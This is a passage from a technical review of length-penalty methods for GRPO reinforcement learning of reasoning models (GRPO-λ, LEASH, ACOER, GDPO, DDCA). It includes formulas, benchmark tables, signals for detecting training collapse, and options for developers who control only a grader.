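GRPO-λ also penalizes only a fifth as many groups, so the lower total pressure may explain part of its stability. A run that penalized a random 20% of groups would test this, but Dai and colleagues don't report one. Because the ranking is relative, a fifth of the groups get the penalty even when the model does badly on the whole batch. The ranking also selects groups whose answers are all correct first, and GRPO enlarges length differences most in those groups. The run's stability suggests that a model can tolerate this if most groups have no length term. But 100 steps are too few to rule out a later collapse,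 since the runs in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* looked healthy until step 400.

Another approach changes the weight to reach a target length. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, reward a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, then subtract

λ × max(0, length / target − 1)

and keep the result between −1 and 1. Here λ is the weight, not Kimi's length score. After each update, λ rises if the average response is longer than the target and falls if it is shorter. With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ = 0.5, a right answer of 8,000 tokens earns 0.5, one of 12,000 earns 0, and one of 20,000 earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. The lower bound also acts as a gate, because a wrong answer already earns −1 and can't lose more for being long.

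The table compares this method with a constant λ, using averages over four competition benchmarks:

| Model and target | Original model | Constant λ | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

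For the 4-billion-parameter model, adjusting λ helped with the looser length target but made almost no difference with the tighter one, where accuracy fell by more than 5 points whether λ was adjusted or constant. The adjustment responds only to length, so it keeps strengthening the penalty while responses exceed the target, even if accuracy is falling. Li and colleagues set each constant λ to the starting value of the adjusted one, so a better-chosen constant might have performed as well as the adjusted λ.

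ACOER, the method that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* proposes, responds to accuracy instead. A wrong answer earns nothing for its length. A right answer with ℓ reasoning tokens earns

1 + α × log(1 + 5 × (1 − ℓ / B)) / log 6

The budget, B, is 85% of the running average length of right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02 and can range from 0.01 to 0.5. After a warm-up of 200 steps, each update raises α by 2% unless average accuracy has dropped by at least two percentage points over the last 100 steps, in which case it lowers α by 5%.

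The printed formula doesn't work for many right answers because its logarithm is undefined once ℓ reaches 1.2 × B, only 2% above the running average. The training code must handle longer answers in some other way, which the paper doesn't describe. The moving budget also stays 15% below the current average, so above the 512-token minimum only the adjustment of α can reduce the pressure to shorten answers.

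ACOER cut Qwen3-1.7B's responses on MATH-500 by 62%, from 5,553 tokens to 2,134, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 88.4%. GRPO without any length term had already cut them by 26% with no loss. The results by difficulty were less even:

| MATH-500 level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2,814 | 603 |
| 2 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 3,266 | 845 |
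| 3 | 91.4% | 92.4% | 4,374 | 1,580 |
| 4 | 89.8% | 90.6% | 6,062 | 2,071 |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4% | 74.6% | 8,404 | 3,986 |

The loss at level 5 may be partly chance. On MATH-Hard, a larger set of 1,324 hard problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%.

ACOER's control loop lowers α when accuracy falls, but this relaxes the length pressure only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The method trains with ordinary GRPO, so α cancels out in groups where every answer is right. The ACOER run didn't collapse, but neither did one of the two runs with a fixed bonus for short right answers, so one successful run is weak evidence that the control loop prevents collapse.

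### Changing how the advantages are computed

GDPO addresses the normalization itself. It calculates a separate group-normalized advantage for each reward, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them. It then normalizes the totals over the whole batch. The table applies the first part of this calculation to the mixed group from the section on group normalization, with a linear length penalty:

| Tokens | Answer | Correctness advantage | Length advantage | Total, length weight 1 | Total, length weight 0.3 |
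|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | wrong | −1.00 | +1.34 | +0.34 | −0.60 |
| 2,000 | wrong | −1.00 | +0.45 | −0.55 | −0.87 |
| 3,000 | right | +1.00 | −0.45 | +0.55 | +0.87 |
| 4,000 | right | +1.00 | −1.34 | −0.34 | +0.60 |

Normalizing the terms separately scales even a very weak length term up to the same size as the correctness term before weighting. Multiplying the length penalty by 0.003 before normalization would therefore not change this table. At equal weights, the shortest wrong answer gets a positive total and the longest right answer gets a negative one.

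A length weight of 0.3 also has different effects in the two algorithms. In this mixed group, an extra 1,000 tokens lower the total by 0.27 in GDPO and 0.08 in GRPO. In a group with the same lengths but all wrong or all right answers, the totals range from −0.40 to +0.40 in GDPO and from −1.34 to +1.34 in GRPO. A small length weight therefore has a stronger effect in mixed groups under GDPO, and it still affects the size of the totals in uniform groups, where it cancels under GRPO. GDPO's batch step rescales all the totals together, so the weight would cancel only if every group in the batch were uniform.

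Liu and colleagues give a different reason for separate normalization, which is that GRPO can assign the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. With two rollouts, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2 under GRPO, whereas GDPO doubles the advantages in the second case. But their example with three rollouts doesn't show a difference between the methods when the rewards have equal weights. If two answers are right but too long and the third is wrong but short, each earns a total of 1 and GRPO gives no update. GDPO gives no update either, because its correctness and length advantages are exact opposites and add up to zero.

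The clearest evidence for GDPO comes from programming, where both algorithms used the same gated length reward and produced similar shares of responses over the limit. GDPO passed more test cases on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and longer responses are unlikely to explain the gain.

Separate normalization worked less well in Wang's experiments with household agents and a prediction reward. It prevented collapse, but two runs completed only 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks in the final evaluation, compared with 40.7% to 48.6% for agents trained without the prediction reward. Discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented collapse but left the success rate about 10 points below the baseline. Neither method worked as well as removing the division by the standard deviation.

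But removing that division can make a useful reward too weak to learn from. When Liu and colleagues removed it in their tool-calling experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not learn the required format in any of five runs. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of its responses had the right format, and with GDPO, 80.7% did. The format reward was small compared with the correctness reward and rare at first, so the model may have needed normalization to enlarge it. If a length penalty became too weak in the same way, responses would stay long, which is usually less harmful than lost accuracy.

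DDCA, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, also avoids dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If n of the N answers in a group are right, the advantage of a right answer is

A_i = correctness advantage − β × (n / N) × (s_i − average s of the other right answers)

Here s_i is a sigmoid of the response's length, standardized over the right answers only, and β is the weight. Both parts compare a response with the average of the others. Wrong answers have no length advantage, and the factor n / N weakens the penalty on problems the model rarely solves.

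For four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens and β = 0.2, DDCA gives the longest an advantage of −0.08, compared with −1.34 in GRPO. Length still determines the direction of the update, but the update is much smaller. Because DDCA standardizes lengths, correct answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would get the same four advantages as these.

Peng and colleagues tested each part of the method on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

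| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% | 4,662 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length term | 86.1% | 4,166 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| DDCA | 86.2% | 3,248 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DDCA without the n / N factor | 86.3% | 3,044 | 21.9% | 8,992 |
| DDCA with lengths compared across all answers | 86.5% | 3,973 | 25.4% | 11,111 |

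Weakening the length penalty on hard problems seems to have preserved accuracy on the AIME. Comparing right answers only with one another made the penalty effective. Without that comparison, results were close to those from training with no length term.

But the AIME differences are small and depend on β. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1% as β rose from 0.2 to 0.5, and every value was below the 26.5% in the main results. On DeepScaleR, DDCA used 26% fewer tokens on average than training without a length term, but its AIME accuracy was one percentage point lower.

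### What to monitor

Average total reward can rise while accuracy falls if a better length score offsets the loss, so developers need to log correctness and length separately. Even then, overall accuracy can hide a loss on hard problems, as ACOER's results by difficulty suggest.

Logging length separately for right and wrong answers also helps. Shorter right answers are usually the aim, but if wrong answers get shorter and accuracy doesn't improve, the model may be stopping before it has worked through the problem. Tests on hard problems should allow long responses, since a tight token limit can hide the loss of useful reasoning.

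The share of groups in which every rollout has the same total reward may give early warning of collapse. According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, this share stayed below 0.35 in stable runs, but in runs that collapsed it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. The paper reports this in two sentences and doesn't plot the share.

The pattern is also hard to explain. If the reward varies continuously with length, a group's rewards have no spread only when its answers are all right or all wrong and have the same number of reasoning tokens. That could happen if the model stopped writing a separate reasoning section, which would make every count zero, but the paper doesn't report whether it did. A more reliable measure is the share of groups that are uniform in correctness alone, with all-right and all-wrong groups counted separately.

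Wang tested a warning rule for the prediction reward. It raised an alarm when the prediction score was at least 95% of its maximum, episodes ran to at least 95% of the step limit, and the randomness of the model's choices had declined. It gave warning 13 to 73 steps before three collapses that Wang had not used to set the rule, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. For a length penalty, the closest equivalent would be an alarm when the length score is near its maximum while correctness is flat or falling, but none of these studies tested that rule.

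Early detection matters because a collapsed model may not recover. In his runs, Wang tried gradually removing the prediction reward after the decline had begun and removing the division by the standard deviation after collapse, but neither restored any success. Regular checkpoints let a developer return to a point before the decline.

### What a grader alone can do

Some developers don't control the training algorithm. On a hosted reinforcement fine-tuning service, for example, the customer may supply only the training problems and a grader, the program that scores each response. The repairs differ in how much control they need:

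| Repair | What the developer must control |
|---|---|
| Gate on correctness, fixed token budget or fixed tolerance | A grader that sees one response and its length |
| Budget or penalty that depends on the problem's difficulty | The grader, plus lengths and success rates measured before training |
| Delayed penalty | The grader, plus the option to continue training from a checkpoint |
| Lazy penalty, JET's length reward | A grader that sees the whole group; the lazy penalty also needs batch accuracy |
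| GRPO-λ, LEASH, ACOER | Rewards that depend on statistics from the batch or from earlier steps |
| GDPO, DDCA, removal of the standard deviation | The calculation of advantages |

A grader that sees one response at a time can still use a length budget specific to each problem. Before training, the developer can sample several responses to each problem, record how often the model succeeds and how long its correct responses are, and store a budget with the problem. Moonshot AI's Toggle fixes its budgets in a similar way. But a grader that receives only the final answer can't measure or penalize the length of the reasoning.

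GRPO normalizes scores within each group, so even a small length penalty can produce a large advantage. Suppose a grader gives right answers 1.2 up to a budget of 4,000 tokens and slightly less beyond that. If all four answers in a group are right and within the budget, their scores are equal and the group produces no update. But if one of the four runs to 4,100 tokens and earns 1.195, GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.73, the largest possible penalty in a group of four. A budget reduces the number of groups in which length decides the update, but not the size of the advantages in those groups.

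Choosing which problems to train on also offers some protection. Dai and colleagues used only problems of medium difficulty, and Li and colleagues removed those that a model solved in all or none of four attempts. With either choice, fewer groups at first have answers that are all right or all wrong, but such groups become more common again as the model improves.

If a service doesn't disclose how it normalizes rewards, a developer can run two short training jobs on problems the model almost always solves, with length weights that differ by a factor of ten. If responses shorten at nearly the same rate in both, the service is probably dividing by the group's standard deviation, and a smaller weight won't make the length term safe.
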